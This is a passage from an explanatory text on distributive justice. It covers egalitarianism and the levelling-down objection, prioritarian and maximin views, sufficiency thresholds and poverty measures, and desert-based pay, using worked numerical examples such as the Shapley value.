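A few egalitarians deny step 2, and hold that equality has value in some settings but not in others, such as a world where everyone is blind. The American philosopher Larry Temkin denied step 5. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he traced its appeal to a principle he called the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse or better than another unless it is worse or better for someone. As a counterexample, he imagined mass murderers coming to fare better than saints, while the saints' own lives stay exactly as they were. Many people would think this change worse in one way, though it is worse for nobody.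 If they are right, the Slogan is false, and we can't use it to show that equality never matters when it helps no one. "Equality is not all that matters," Temkin wrote. "But it matters some." He accepted that a world where only some are blind is worse in one respect than a world where all are, but he would not blind anybody.

*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the Slogan by arguing that freedom, rights and virtue can all count as good *for* people, while equality of outcome cannot. A simpler answer to Temkin is that the objection doesn't need the Slogan. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) pointed out that somebody might think it good to keep a promise even when this benefits no one, and still see nothing good in everyone's becoming equally badly off. That seems right, but it leaves only intuition to support step 5, and Temkin complained that an insistent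 denial is not an argument. Parfit thought the objection had considerable force but was not decisive.

### Inequality as a set of complaints

In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) explained that egalitarians object to inequality because they think it unfair when one person fares worse than another without having chosen to or being to blame for it. Envy need not lie behind this objection, though critics often say it does. An egalitarian who is much better off than any ancient clan leader was can still condemn the gap between those leaders and their followers. The objection doesn't apply to gaps that result from the worse-off people's own fault or choice, such as the one between parents who freely make sacrifices and the children who benefit.

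On this account a situation's inequality is built up from individual complaints. The best-off person has none and the worst-off person has the largest. There are several ways to measure a complaint. Cowell and Ebert list three reference points that Temkin considered: the best-off person, everyone who is better off, and the average. We then have to combine the complaints, by adding them up or by looking at the largest. Take ten people, some at 20 and the rest at 10:

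| | One person at 10 | Five people at 10 | Nine people at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints against the best-off person, added up | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Complaints against everyone better off, added up | 90 | 250 | 90 |
| Complaints against the average, added up | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Largest complaint against everyone better off | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.047 | 0.167 | 0.082 |

From left to right, inequality gets steadily worse in the top row and steadily better in the fourth. In the other three it gets worse and then better. Temkin (2001), in *Inequality*, thought all three patterns had some appeal. When he asked audiences for the worst inequality in history, many named medieval Europe, where a few lords lived in luxury above a mass of serfs. That fits the top row. But people also find it especially unfair when a bully picks on one person and leaves everyone else alone, which fits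 the fourth. He counted at least twelve aspects of inequality that shape our judgements.

One consequence of his account dismayed Temkin. If four of the nine people at 10 rise to 20, every row but the top one shows more inequality, although four people have gained and nobody has lost. He did not conclude that we should leave the four at 10. We might just need a reason other than equality for helping them.

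Temkin also doubted that equal lifetime totals make everything fair. He imagined two equally deserving servants of God. One has forty years of blessings while the other has forty years of misery, and then they change places. A measure taken over whole lives would show no inequality, just as the Gini for Ben and Chloe's pay falls to 0 over the fortnight, but Temkin thought the servants would still have something to object to.

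Adding up complaints causes trouble for anyone who wants to give inequality much weight. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, considered a population in which one person is at 2 and everybody else is at 1. With *n* people there are *n* − 1 complaints of one unit each. Bringing the better-off person down to 1 removes all of them and loses only one unit of welfare. An egalitarian who doesn't want to call this an improvement overall must count each unit of complaint for less than 1/(*n* − 1) of a unit of welfare. That limit is about a millionth in a population of a million, and it approaches zero as the population grows. Averaged measures and the Gini coefficient avoid the problem, because one person's good luck affects them less in larger populations. This looks like a good reason to prefer them, but using them means giving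 up Temkin's idea that if one unfair gap is bad, two must be worse.

### Priority for the worse off

Perhaps people who want to help the poor, even if the rich lose something, do not need to care about equality. On the *prioritarian view*, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whatever others have. Parfit compared this to altitude. Climbers find it harder to breathe the higher they go, and this would be true even if nobody were below them.

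In its standard formal version, prioritarians judge a distribution by a sum:

value = *f*(*w*₁) + *f*(*w*₂) + … + *f*(*wₙ*)

Here *w* is a person's welfare and *f* is a function that is the same for everybody. It is strictly increasing, so more welfare always adds value, and strictly concave, so each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The square root is one such function. If two people have welfare levels of 9 and 16, the total value is 3 + 4 = 7. Two people with equal welfare would need 12.25 each to produce the same value, since √12.25 = 3.5. Their total welfare would be 24.5 instead of 25, so a prioritarian who uses the square root would give up to half a unit of total welfare to have the rest shared equally.

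The Atkinson index uses the same mathematics on incomes. In the case of Sen's disabled person, the square root turned coins into welfare, whereas in the prioritarian formula it turns welfare into moral value. A prioritarian can apply both, and then has two reasons to move coins from rich to poor: they usually produce more welfare there, and the welfare counts for more. Utilitarians have only the first reason, which is why they gave the disabled person 240 of the 1,200 coins. Under the square-root formula the disabled person's share rises to about 464, still below half. It reaches 600 if *f* is the logarithm and about 736 if *f* is −1/*w*, which gives even more priority to the worse off. Mild priority is therefore still open to Sen's complaint about utilitarianism, and prioritarians have to decide how strong theirs should be. Parfit thought we could only use our judgement.

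The ranking in the Divided World depends on the same decision. For one person from each half, the square root gives the unequal world a total of 10 + 14.1 = 24.1 and the equal one 23.7, so the unequal world ranks higher, whereas with −1/*w* the equal world does. A prioritarian can therefore prefer the equal world without thinking inequality bad, but only by giving the worse off a good deal of priority.

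Prioritarians differ from egalitarians in that the value they give to one person's gain does not depend on how well off others are. Suppose one of two people rises from 9 to 10. Under the prioritarian sum of square roots, this adds about 0.16, whether the other person is at 5, 16 or 1,000. A simple egalitarian formula takes total welfare and subtracts a quarter of the gap between the two people. Under this formula, the same rise adds 1.25 if the other person is at 16, because the gap narrows, but only 0.75 if the other person is at 5, because the gap widens.

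If the person at 16 is levelled down to 9, the egalitarian total falls from 25 to 18, but the deduction for inequality also falls, from 1.75 to 0, so on the egalitarian view the outcome is better in that one respect. The prioritarian value falls from 7 to 6, and no part of that sum goes up.

Temkin doubted that this gives prioritarians much of an advantage. Drawing on the philosopher Ingmar Persson, he noted that they think it better to raise someone from 9 to 10 than someone else from 16 to 17, although both would gain the same amount. So they too judge outcomes by something beyond how much people benefit. This is a problem for prioritarians who rely on the spirit of the Slogan, but less of one for those who rely only on their intuition about levelling down, since prioritarianism never requires them to see anything good in a change that hurts some people and helps no one.

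### Maximin, leximin and the difference principle

The more sharply *f* bends, the more the result depends on the person at the bottom. *Maximin* is the extreme case, in which we rank distributions by the welfare of the worst-off person and ignore everybody else. *Leximin* adds a way to break ties. If the worst off do equally well in two distributions, we compare the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Consider four ways of running a small society:

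| Scheme | Welfare of three people | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 9.5 |
| B | 12, 20, 40 | 72 | 14.3 |
| C | 13, 14, 15 | 42 | 11.2 |
| D | 13, 14, 30 | 57 | 12.8 |

Only someone who cared solely about equality would choose A. A utilitarian would choose B, and so would a prioritarian using the square root. Maximin ranks C and D joint first, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of D.

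Rawls's *difference principle* requires that social and economic inequalities work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. It resembles maximin, but Rawls applied it to primary goods instead of welfare, and Parfit lists three more restrictions: it applies only to the basic structure of society, it operates alongside principles of equal liberty and equality of opportunity, and it concerns a representative member of the worst-off group, not each individual.

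Rawls was unclear about ties like the one between C and D. He compared an outcome in which two people are equally well off with one in which one of them is better off and the other is no worse off. In one passage he preferred the equal outcome. In his diagram the two outcomes are equally good. But his claim that the difference principle is compatible with efficiency implies that the unequal outcome is better. Parfit took this last position to be Rawls's real view, and on that reading the difference principle is a form of leximin.

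The usual objection to maximin is that it favours moving from B to C, which gives the worst-off person one more unit and takes 6 and 25 from the others. It would still favour the move if the gain were a thousandth of a unit and the losses a thousand times larger. Rawls replied in *A Theory of Justice* that he meant the principle for choosing institutions, not for such abstract possibilities. He expected equal liberty, open opportunity and a competitive economy to prevent such lopsided choices from arising. He also often assumed that the prospects of different groups are "close-knit", so that changing one group's prospects always changes the others'.

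This may be true of real societies, but it concerns which choices we will face, and the objection was about what would be right if we did face this one. Parfit thought absolute priority too extreme even within Rawls's restrictions, at least for someone who does not care how people compare. He found a better defence in the political philosopher Brian Barry. In that defence, we begin with equal shares, because nobody deserves their natural talents, and allow departures only if they are not worse for those who end up with least. This gives the worst off a veto, but it relies on an objection to inequality that prioritarians do not share. We will come later to Rawls's own argument, which is based on a choice people make without knowing who they will be.

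### When only one person is affected

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009) raises a different objection to prioritarianism. In Parfit's version of their case, a stranger called Tom is equally likely to be very badly off, with a welfare of 10, or very well off, with a welfare of 80. We must choose between two options now, without knowing which he will be, and we can't ask him. The first raises him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off. The second raises him from 80 to 91 if he is well off. His expected welfare is 50 with the first option and 50.5 with the second, so the second is the better bet for him. But the average of the square roots of his possible welfare levels is 6.7 with the first and 6.4 with the second, so a prioritarian would choose the worse bet on his behalf.

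Otsuka and Voorhoeve thought this unreasonable when nobody else's interests are at stake. If Tom is certainly badly off and another stranger, Ted, is certainly well off, they agree that we should help Tom, because a gain for Ted doesn't make up for Tom's loss. But when both possible lives are Tom's, the chance of a better one can compensate him for the risk of a worse one. Prioritarians give the same answer in both cases, and the objection is that they therefore overlook the difference between one person and two.

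Parfit replied with an intermediate case, in which there is an equal chance that Tom is badly off and Ted well off, or the reverse. Here Otsuka would help whichever of them is badly off, yet Tom's chances and possible benefits are the same as when he was the only person affected. In both cases, if Tom turns out to be badly off and we have not helped him, we can tell him that we took the better bet for him. Parfit asks why Tom should accept that answer in one case but not in the other.

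Otsuka answers that in the case with Ted, two people have competing claims, and one will certainly lose out to someone better off. Parfit thought that certainty could not matter so much, because an act worth choosing for its certain effects is normally worth choosing when those effects are only likely. His argument addresses the certainty but not entirely the competition between claims, because when Tom is the only person affected, nobody is put ahead of him.

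*In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) allowed that prioritarians may disregard the unity of a single life, but denied that this counts directly against a view about distributive justice, which concerns shares among different people. Otsuka has also found a case that favours prioritarians. According to *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien, 2026), one outcome in that case seems better than another, and prioritarians can explain why but egalitarians seem unable to.

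Egalitarians would often help Tom in the same way as prioritarians. If most other people are at 50, raising him from 10 to 20 narrows the gap between him and them, while raising him from 80 to 91 widens it. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this, and set such comparisons aside when they state their objection. The two views diverge fully only if Tom is alone in the world, because then there is no inequality to reduce. In that case, an egalitarian who also cares about welfare can take the bet that is better for him, while a prioritarian using the square root still has to take the worse one.

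## Need and the idea of having enough

A prioritarian formula gives extra weight to the worse off at every level of welfare, so a benefit to a millionaire counts for slightly more than an equal benefit to a billionaire. Some philosophers find this absurd. They hold the *sufficientarian view* that what matters is whether everyone has enough, and that above this threshold it stops mattering who has more. A natural place for the threshold is the point at which people can meet their needs, but it isn't always clear what counts as a need.

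### Needs and wants

We often want things we don't need, and a child who refuses vegetables needs something he doesn't want. The difference matters because other people usually have only a weak reason to give you something just because you want it, but they seem to have a strong reason to give you food or medicine you need.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a dispute over whether needs have special moral force. Brian Barry doubted it because he thought every statement about needs refers to some further purpose. "Mary needs a hat", for example, is short for something like "Mary needs a hat in order to avoid sunburn". If so, only the purpose matters. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. David Wiggins answered that some needs are *categorical*, meaning that a person must have the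 thing to escape harm. It would be bizarre to ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for, because avoiding harm is part of what "need" means here, not a further purpose that the baby might or might not have.

Wiggins seems right about the baby, but his definition doesn't say how much harm counts. Many people now regard refrigerators, central heating and internet access as needs, although their grandparents would have called them luxuries. Critics therefore suspect that a need is only a desire that people have come to expect others to satisfy. That doesn't follow, because the harm can stay the same while the means of avoiding it changes. People could be shut out of work long before the internet existed, but now some can't apply for jobs without it.

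Needs don't always outrank wants. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which would improve their health, and an extension to their library. Only the equipment meets a need, but it would be odd to insist on it if the scholars care more about the books.

What people need from others also depends on what they already have. Everyone needs sleep, but this gives us no reason to offer a bed to someone who has just woken up. If Chloe had 500 coins in savings, she would still need 700 to live on but only 200 from the pot.

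Even the clearest needs can add up to more than a society can meet. Some patients need dialysis or an organ transplant, and a society that tried to meet every medical need in full might have little left for anything else. Philosophers call this the problem of bottomless pits.

### What "enough for everyone" leaves open

In *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, the computer scientists Mendez and Kampik (2025) write the requirement as a formal test. A distribution passes if each person receives, in total, at least as much as they need. In a stricter version, each person must receive exactly as much as they need.

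When Ana, Ben and Chloe share 1,200 coins, only the division by need passes. With 1,500 coins, a great many divisions pass. Ana could take all 300 spare coins, or the three could have 100 extra each. With 900 coins, as we saw earlier, no division passes. Here are three candidates:

| Division of 900 coins | Ana | Ben | Chloe | People with enough | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest needs first | 200 | 300 | 400 | 2 | 300 |
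| Same percentage of each need | 150 | 225 | 525 | 0 | 175 |
| Same shortfall for each | 100 | 200 | 600 | 0 | 100 |

The shortfalls add up to 300 coins in every row, so the total doesn't help us choose. We compare rules for such shortages later.

### Frankfurt's ten people

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt began the modern debate in 1987 with an example in which ten people have 40 units of a resource and each needs at least 5 to survive. If they share equally, each gets 4 units and all ten die, but eight could survive if they got 5 units each. Frankfurt concluded that economic equality has no moral importance in itself, and that if everyone had enough, it would not matter whether some had more than others.

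Frankfurt was partly objecting to the utilitarian argument for moving money from rich to poor, which assumes that each extra bit of money adds less welfare than the one before. In his example, the first four units of a resource save nobody and the fifth saves a life, so the assumption fails.

The example refutes the view that a resource should always be shared equally. It does less to support sufficiency, because nearly every other view supports the same choice. Equal shares would kill all ten people, so feeding eight is better for eight and worse for nobody. In terms of welfare, insisting on equal shares here is levelling down. Utilitarians and prioritarians would feed the eight, and so would egalitarians who also care about welfare, perhaps after drawing lots for the places.

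Frankfurt also put his threshold well above survival. He thought a person has enough money when he is content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more. A starving person's prospects change abruptly at the fifth unit, but a comfortable person's prospects don't seem to change so abruptly when he becomes a little more comfortable.

In *Sufficiency or Priority?*, the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji distinguished the idea that differences among very well-off people are morally insignificant from the idea that equality is no ideal at all. He thought that the argument against equality made by Frankfurt and the British philosopher Roger Crisp supports less than they believed. Someone could not mind the gap between a millionaire and a billionaire and still object to the gap between a billionaire and a person who has just enough.

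### Casal's two theses

Paula Casal's article *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) introduced the terms usually used in this debate. The *positive thesis* is that it matters that people reach the threshold. The *negative thesis* is that some other principles of distribution, such as equality and priority, do not apply above the threshold, so inequality among people who all have enough does not matter. Hardly anyone rejects the positive thesis. Even Temkin, who thinks inequality is bad in itself, grants that the urgency of great suffering may explain much of the priority we give to people in need.

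*Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer, 2021) quotes Casal's counterexample to the negative thesis. All the patients in a hospital already have enough medicine, food and comfort when it receives a donation that includes spare rooms for visitors, delicious meals and the best in world cinema. The administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients. Casal called this unfair, but someone who accepts the negative thesis seems unable to agree.

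One reply is to raise the threshold until nobody above it could have any complaint of justice, but this saves the negative thesis by making it trivial. Another reply is that inequality is harmless once people are "free from duress", as the philosophers David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen put it. It also seems possible to blame the administrators for their favouritism without objecting to the inequality it produced. If the donor's van had broken down outside one ward and the food would have spoiled on the way to the others, the complaint would be weaker, though it would not quite disappear, since the films could still go round the wards in turn. Farrelly (2007) writes in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* that Casal concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but can't replace them.

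Crisp combined the two theses in a single principle of compassion. He set the threshold at the level where an impartial spectator, who cares about everyone without favouritism, would stop feeling compassion. People below the threshold have absolute priority over people above it, and among those below, the worse off have more priority. People above the threshold have no priority over one another.

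Casal found it strange that people who reach the line should "suddenly plummet from having absolute priority to no priority whatsoever". The American philosopher Richard Arneson similarly objected that a small change in the facts should not produce a large change in what we ought to do. If the line is at 10, a modest gain for one person at 9 outranks any gain for a million people at 10. Robert Huseby, who defends sufficiency, welcomes this result because it stops benefits to people near the top from outweighing benefits to the worst off. That is a good reason to put people at 2 ahead of people at 100, but it doesn't explain the sharp break between 9 and 10.

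Temkin objected to relying on compassion because we may feel equally sorry for two people below the line but think that only one is entitled to compensation, since the other is there through her own fault. Anders Herlitz replies that a theory does better to ignore fault when people are very badly off. This is plausible for emergency care but less clear for a threshold set much higher.

Liam Shields defended a more cautious version in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012). He claimed only that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that our reasons for benefiting them further change once they have enough, which he called the *shift thesis*. For example, we might want every child to learn to read and count because this is good for each of them. Beyond a certain level, schooling also helps some children beat others to the best jobs, so we might start to care about equal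 chances. Someone who accepts the shift thesis can condemn the hospital administrators.

But Shields's view settles much less about what is fair. An egalitarian who gives extra weight to desperate need could accept it, and it leaves open how to share luxuries. *Why not More Equality?* describes Shields as agnostic about inequality above the threshold rather than indifferent to it, and his theory as a partial view of justice.

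Timmer defends sufficiency by comparing it with Rawls's theory, which gives basic liberties absolute priority over equal opportunity, and equal opportunity absolute priority over resources. He argues that critics who object to sudden jumps in priority should object to Rawls as well. Many have, including H. L. A. Hart. But Rawls's jumps are between different kinds of good, such as free speech and money. A sufficientarian has to explain a jump between two amounts of the same good, which seems harder.

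Some sufficientarians reduce the jump in priority at the threshold by adding more thresholds. Huseby has proposed two, one at subsistence and one at contentment, and Benbaji allows several, with more priority for people below the lower ones. Each added threshold makes the jumps smaller, and with enough of them the view becomes hard to distinguish from prioritarianism.

### Measuring how far people fall short

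Economists who study poverty face the same choices in a more practical form. In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke put the main measures of poverty into one formula:

P = (1/N) Σ ((z − y)/z)^α, summed over the poor

Here N is the size of the whole population, z is the poverty line and y is a poor person's income. The number α (alpha) determines how much the depth of someone's poverty matters. If α is 0, every poor person counts as 1 and the formula gives the *headcount*, the share of people below the line. If α is 1, it gives the *poverty gap*, the average shortfall as a fraction of the line, counting people above the line as having none. If α is 2, it gives the *squared gap*, which gives disproportionately more weight to large shortfalls.

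Suppose the line is 10 and there are two people, one at 2 and one at 9:

| | Now | One more coin for the person at 2 | One more coin for the person at 9 | One coin moves from the person at 2 to the person at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Poverty gap | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Squared gap | 0.325 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.405 |

A government that wants to reduce the headcount should give the next coin to the person at 9, and could even take it from the person at 2. One that wants to reduce the squared gap should give it to the person at 2. Giving a new coin to either person reduces the poverty gap by the same amount.

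The philosopher Shlomi Segall raised a problem for sufficientarians who want as many people as possible to have enough. They would help Smith rather than Jones, even though Smith is better off, because help would lift Smith above the threshold and Jones only to just below it. Many sufficientarians agree that this is wrong and reject the number of people above the threshold as a guide to policy.

Yet the headcount gives the right answer about Frankfurt's ten people. With a line of 5, equal shares of 4 produce a headcount of 1 and a squared gap of 0.04. Feeding eight people and leaving two with nothing produces 0.2 on both measures. The squared gap is therefore five times lower, and so better, for the division that kills everyone. It treats a small shortfall as almost harmless, which is often true of incomes but false of starvation. Choosing α sensibly requires knowing how much harm a small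 shortfall does.

Like a prioritarian formula, the squared gap gives each extra coin more weight the poorer the recipient is, but it gives no weight to coins received above the line.

Each person in the workshop has a different line, so we have to divide each shortfall by that person's own need. Ana and Ben have enough under all four rules. Chloe is 300 coins short under equal shares and 500 short if the coins are divided according to hours or output. The headcount is one-third in all three cases, but the squared gap is 0.061 under equal shares and 0.170 under the other two rules. All the measures are 0 when the three share the coins according to need.

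### Who sets the threshold

None of these calculations can start until somebody has chosen a line. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, found that nearly all the recent axiomatic work on sufficiency, which proves what rankings follow from what conditions, simply takes the threshold as given. Their own starting point is a rule that grades every person as having enough or not. They prove that such a rule amounts to applying a threshold exactly when it meets three conditions:

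- Having more never lowers a person's grade.
- A person's grade doesn't depend on what others have.
- Two people with the same things get the same grade.

If the line is set in coins, the workshop breaks the third condition, because 400 coins are enough for Ana but not for Chloe. As in Sen's capability approach, the line has to apply to what people can do with their coins, such as eat properly and keep warm.

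The theorem doesn't determine where the threshold should be. Crisp left the question to the impartial spectator's compassion. Nicole Hassoun has suggested asking what a reasonable, free and caring person would think necessary for a minimally good life. Timmer's "political sufficientarianism" leaves the choice to fair democratic procedures.

Basili and colleagues showed that nobody can gain by manipulating a simple majority vote on a threshold if the number of voters is odd and each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it. Suppose the three must agree on one threshold, and Ana favours 300 coins, Ben 400 and Chloe 700. A majority prefers 400 to any alternative. Chloe gains nothing by demanding 1,000, because 400 is still the middle value. But a threshold of 400 leaves her 300 coins short of what she needs. An honest vote can still go against a minority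 with unusual needs, and if the vote is all that makes a threshold correct, it is hard to see how Chloe could say that this one is too low.

The best-known threshold in practice is the World Bank's international poverty line. The Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains how it is set. Researchers took the most recent national poverty lines of 23 countries that counted as low-income when they set those lines. They converted the lines into international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. The median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04 a day, which they rounded to $3.00. The previous international line was $2.15. This procedure resembles the workshop vote, with governments as the voters, and it also keeps one very high or very low line from moving the result much.

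The update raised the estimated number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 from 713 million to 838 million. This net increase of 125 million understates the effect of the new line, because the Bank also adopted new price data and household surveys, which showed that the world's poorest had higher incomes than it had thought. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) separated these effects. If the line had risen only with inflation, to $2.38, about 540 million people would have counted as extremely poor in 2024. At $3 the figure was 817 million, so the higher line alone added about 277 million people.

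Most of the rise in the World Bank's international poverty line came from a change in measurement. Several low-income countries, mainly in West Africa, had adopted better surveys that recorded more consumption, and they raised their national lines to match. World Bank economists therefore say the new line reflects a better estimate of what basic needs cost, not a more ambitious idea of what escaping poverty means. That seems right for the poorest countries. The Bank accepts that its higher lines, typical of middle-income countries, may also rise because countries expect more as they grow richer. In 2022, about 3.8 billion people lived below the highest of these lines, $8.30 a day.

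Rich countries set their lines higher still, and Britain's is about $32 a day. At a line of $30 a day, 80% of the world's people would count as poor, compared with about 10% at $3. The choice of line affects the trend over time less than it affects the level. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, the number of people living on less than $3 a day fell from around 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026. The Bank expects that number to be higher in 2030 than it is today unless incomes grow faster.

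## Desert: effort, contribution and the problem of joint production

Dividing the 1,200 coins by need gives Chloe 700 for 10 hours of work and Ben 300 for 30. Ben may agree that she needs the money and still think he deserves more than he got. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the usual form of such a claim as "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a person, M is some treatment, and B is the *desert basis*, the fact about S that supports the claim. If Ben says he deserves 600 coins because he worked for 30 hours, Ana can dispute either the amount or the basis.

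A person can deserve something without being legally entitled to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* describes a grandfather who leaves his whole fortune to a rich and vicious grandchild, and nothing to a poor one who always treated him well. The rich grandchild is legally entitled to the money, but the poor one deserves some of it. Likewise, if the three workers had signed a contract for equal shares, Ben would be entitled to 400 coins regardless of what he deserved. Entitlements depend on existing rules, so anyone who thinks those rules are unfair to Ben needs another standard to judge them by.

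Only some facts can be a desert basis, meaning a fact that makes someone deserve something. Hanging an innocent man might deter crime, but he doesn't deserve to hang for that reason. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that a basis must at least be a fact about the person, a condition now known as the *Aboutness Principle*. But this condition doesn't rule out the hanging, because it is a fact about the innocent man that hanging him would deter crime. Some philosophers add that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. That seems too strict, because diners who get sick from a restaurant's spoiled food deserve compensation even though they aren't responsible for their illness.

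### Effort, contribution and burdens

Effort and contribution are the usual bases for pay. Ben ranks above Ana on effort because he worked longer, but below her on contribution because she produced more.

The case for rewarding effort is that people control how hard they work more than they control the results. But someone who takes 30 hours over a 10-hour job hasn't obviously earned three times the pay, and hardly anyone would reward a person for digging holes and filling them in again. The case for rewarding contribution is that other people benefit from what a worker makes, not from the worker's exertion.

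Contribution is hard to define. Michael Boylan imagined two puzzle makers. One receives a puzzle that is already 80% complete and finishes it. The other starts from nothing, completes 80% and stops. On a common view, the first deserves credit for completing a puzzle, although the second did four times as much work.

Some people think instead that extra pay should make up for the burdens of a job, such as danger or boredom. Suppose that an hour of Ana's or Ben's work is a burden worth 5 coins, and that Chloe's work is so unpleasant that an hour of it is worth 20. Ana's burden then comes to 100 coins, Ben's to 150 and Chloe's to 200. If they first cover these burdens and then split the remaining 750 coins equally, Ana gets 350, Ben 400 and Chloe 450. Chloe, who gets the least when pay is based on hours or output, gets the most under this rule. The rule is closer to equality than to either of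 those bases, because it is meant to leave everyone equally well off once we count the burdens of their work.

### Paying people what they add

Economists have a precise measure of a worker's contribution, called the *marginal product*. It is the difference between what a firm produces with the worker and what it would produce if nobody replaced the worker and the firm rearranged everything else as well as it could. Competition pushes wages towards the market value of this difference, because an employer who pays less will lose the worker to a rival and one who pays more will lose money.

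The American economist John Bates Clark argued in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899) that perfectly free competition would give each worker and each owner of capital exactly the wealth that their labour or capital creates. He thought he had found a way to separate the product of labour from the product of everything it works with.

Mankiw (2010), in *Spreading the Wealth Around*, called a modern version of the desert principle the Just Deserts Theory: people's pay should reflect their contribution to society. In 2013 he used it to defend the incomes of the richest 1%. He imagined a society in which everyone earns the same, until an entrepreneur invents something that everyone buys for $100. Each buyer gains from the trade or would not have made it, yet the entrepreneur is now far richer than anybody else. Mankiw saw no injustice in this. He agreed that this defence does not cover income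 from political favours, but judged that most of the very rich had made large contributions.

Many critics disputed Mankiw's facts. *Just Deserts*, an essay on American earnings, argues that he relied on a faulty theory of wages and that bargaining power explains much of what he attributed to contribution. But Noahpinion's *I get what you get in ten years, in two days* (2013) argues that he differs from other economists mainly in his values. Most of them accept the utilitarian argument for moving money from rich to poor, and Mankiw's theory gives it no weight.

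### When the contributions don't add up

Suppose Dana can make 60 pots a week on her own and Eli can make 20. Together they make 120, because she is better at shaping pots and he is better at firing them. Without Dana, Eli would make 20, so her marginal product is 100. Without Eli, Dana would make 60, so his is 60. The pottery cannot pay both of them their marginal product, because that would take 160 pots and they make only 120.

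| Rule | Dana | Eli | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal product | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Marginal product, scaled down to fit | 75 | 45 | 120 |
| Shapley value | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| In proportion to what each makes alone | 90 | 30 | 120 |

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the third rule in 1953. Imagine the group assembling one person at a time, and credit each person with what they add on arrival. If Dana comes first she adds 60, and if she comes second she adds 100. The *Shapley value* is the average over all possible orders, which is 80 for her and 40 for Eli. Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions at once:

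- The shares add up to the whole product.
- People who make the same difference to every possible group get the same share.
- Someone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the same people run two projects, their shares in the combined project are the sums of their shares in each.

These conditions are reasonable, but someone who thinks Dana deserves 90 pots need not accept them all. They describe one fair way to divide the credit but do not show who made which pot.

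Which rule favours workers can also differ between workplaces. Behrle (2025), in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, quotes an example in which an owner's tools are useless without workers, and two workers can produce nothing without the tools. The first worker to join the owner adds $10 and the second adds $7. If each worker gets a marginal product of $7, the owner keeps $3. The Shapley value gives the owner $9 and each worker $4. Behrle doubts that the Shapley value could work for a whole economy, because we would have to say what an analyst at an investment bank would add as the only person in the economy, with no bank and no investments to analyse.

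Marginal products add up to the whole product under certain conditions. Each worker or machine must be a small part of the total, and there must be *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles the output. Suppose a factory's output is 10 times the square root of machines times workers. With 4 machines and 9 workers, it makes 60 units. At the margin, labour adds output at a rate of 3⅓ units per worker and machinery at 7.5 units per machine. Paying at those rates gives the workers 30 units and the owners of the machines 30, which adds up to 60. If output were simply machines times workers, doubling both would quadruple it, and paying at the marginal rates would take 72 units when the factory made only 36. Competition is also necessary, because an employer with no rivals nearby can pay less than the marginal rate.

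### Sen and Hayek on what the market rewards

Sen objected that marginal products don't show who produced what, even when payments based on them add up to total output. In a 1982 review, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), he wrote that marginal products help a firm decide how to use additional resources, but that reading them as each resource's share of the output is a fiction. In the factory, paying at the margin credits the workers with 30 units, but output would fall by 60 if all nine of them left, and by the same amount if all the machines vanished.

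Sen was reviewing a book by the economist P. T. Bauer, who saw no obvious injustice in higher incomes for those who produce more. Sen complained that this view confuses owning productive things with being productive. He also pointed out that an Indian barber may produce no less than a British one and will still earn much less. Bauer replied in The New York Review of Books that nobody had taken the money from the Indian barber, and that incomes reflect a whole society's aptitudes, motivations and policies. But if so, a barber's pay depends heavily on the society around him, which makes it a poor measure of what he personally deserves.

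The market value of someone's work also depends on who is buying. A barber with richer customers can charge more than an equally good barber with poorer ones, because people with more money will pay more for the same benefit.

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek, one of the market's best-known defenders, agreed that it does not reward merit. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he distinguished the value of what a person does for others from the person's merit, which depends on things like intention, effort and sacrifice. If two prospectors dig equally hard and one strikes gold, the difference in their rewards has nothing to do with merit. Hayek thought this was right, because paying people by merit would require somebody to judge everyone's motives and effort, and he did not think a free society could give anyone that power. Unlike Clark's defence of market incomes, Hayek's does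 not depend on people deserving them.

### Undeserved talents

Bauer had asked why, if inherited wealth is objectionable, inherited intelligence and good looks are not. Three decades later, in a reply to Mankiw quoted in Equitable Growth's *Evening Must-Read*, the economist Robert Solow argued that nobody deserves the part of their income that comes from their parents' wealth, connections or DNA. In his view, being born clever or tall may raise the market value of someone's work without making them deserve more.

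The best-known version of this thought is in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. On the usual reading, it has four steps:

1. Nobody deserves their natural talents, or the upbringing that formed their character.
2. What people contribute depends on these things, and so does their willingness to make an effort.
3. A person can deserve something on a certain basis only if they also deserve the basis.
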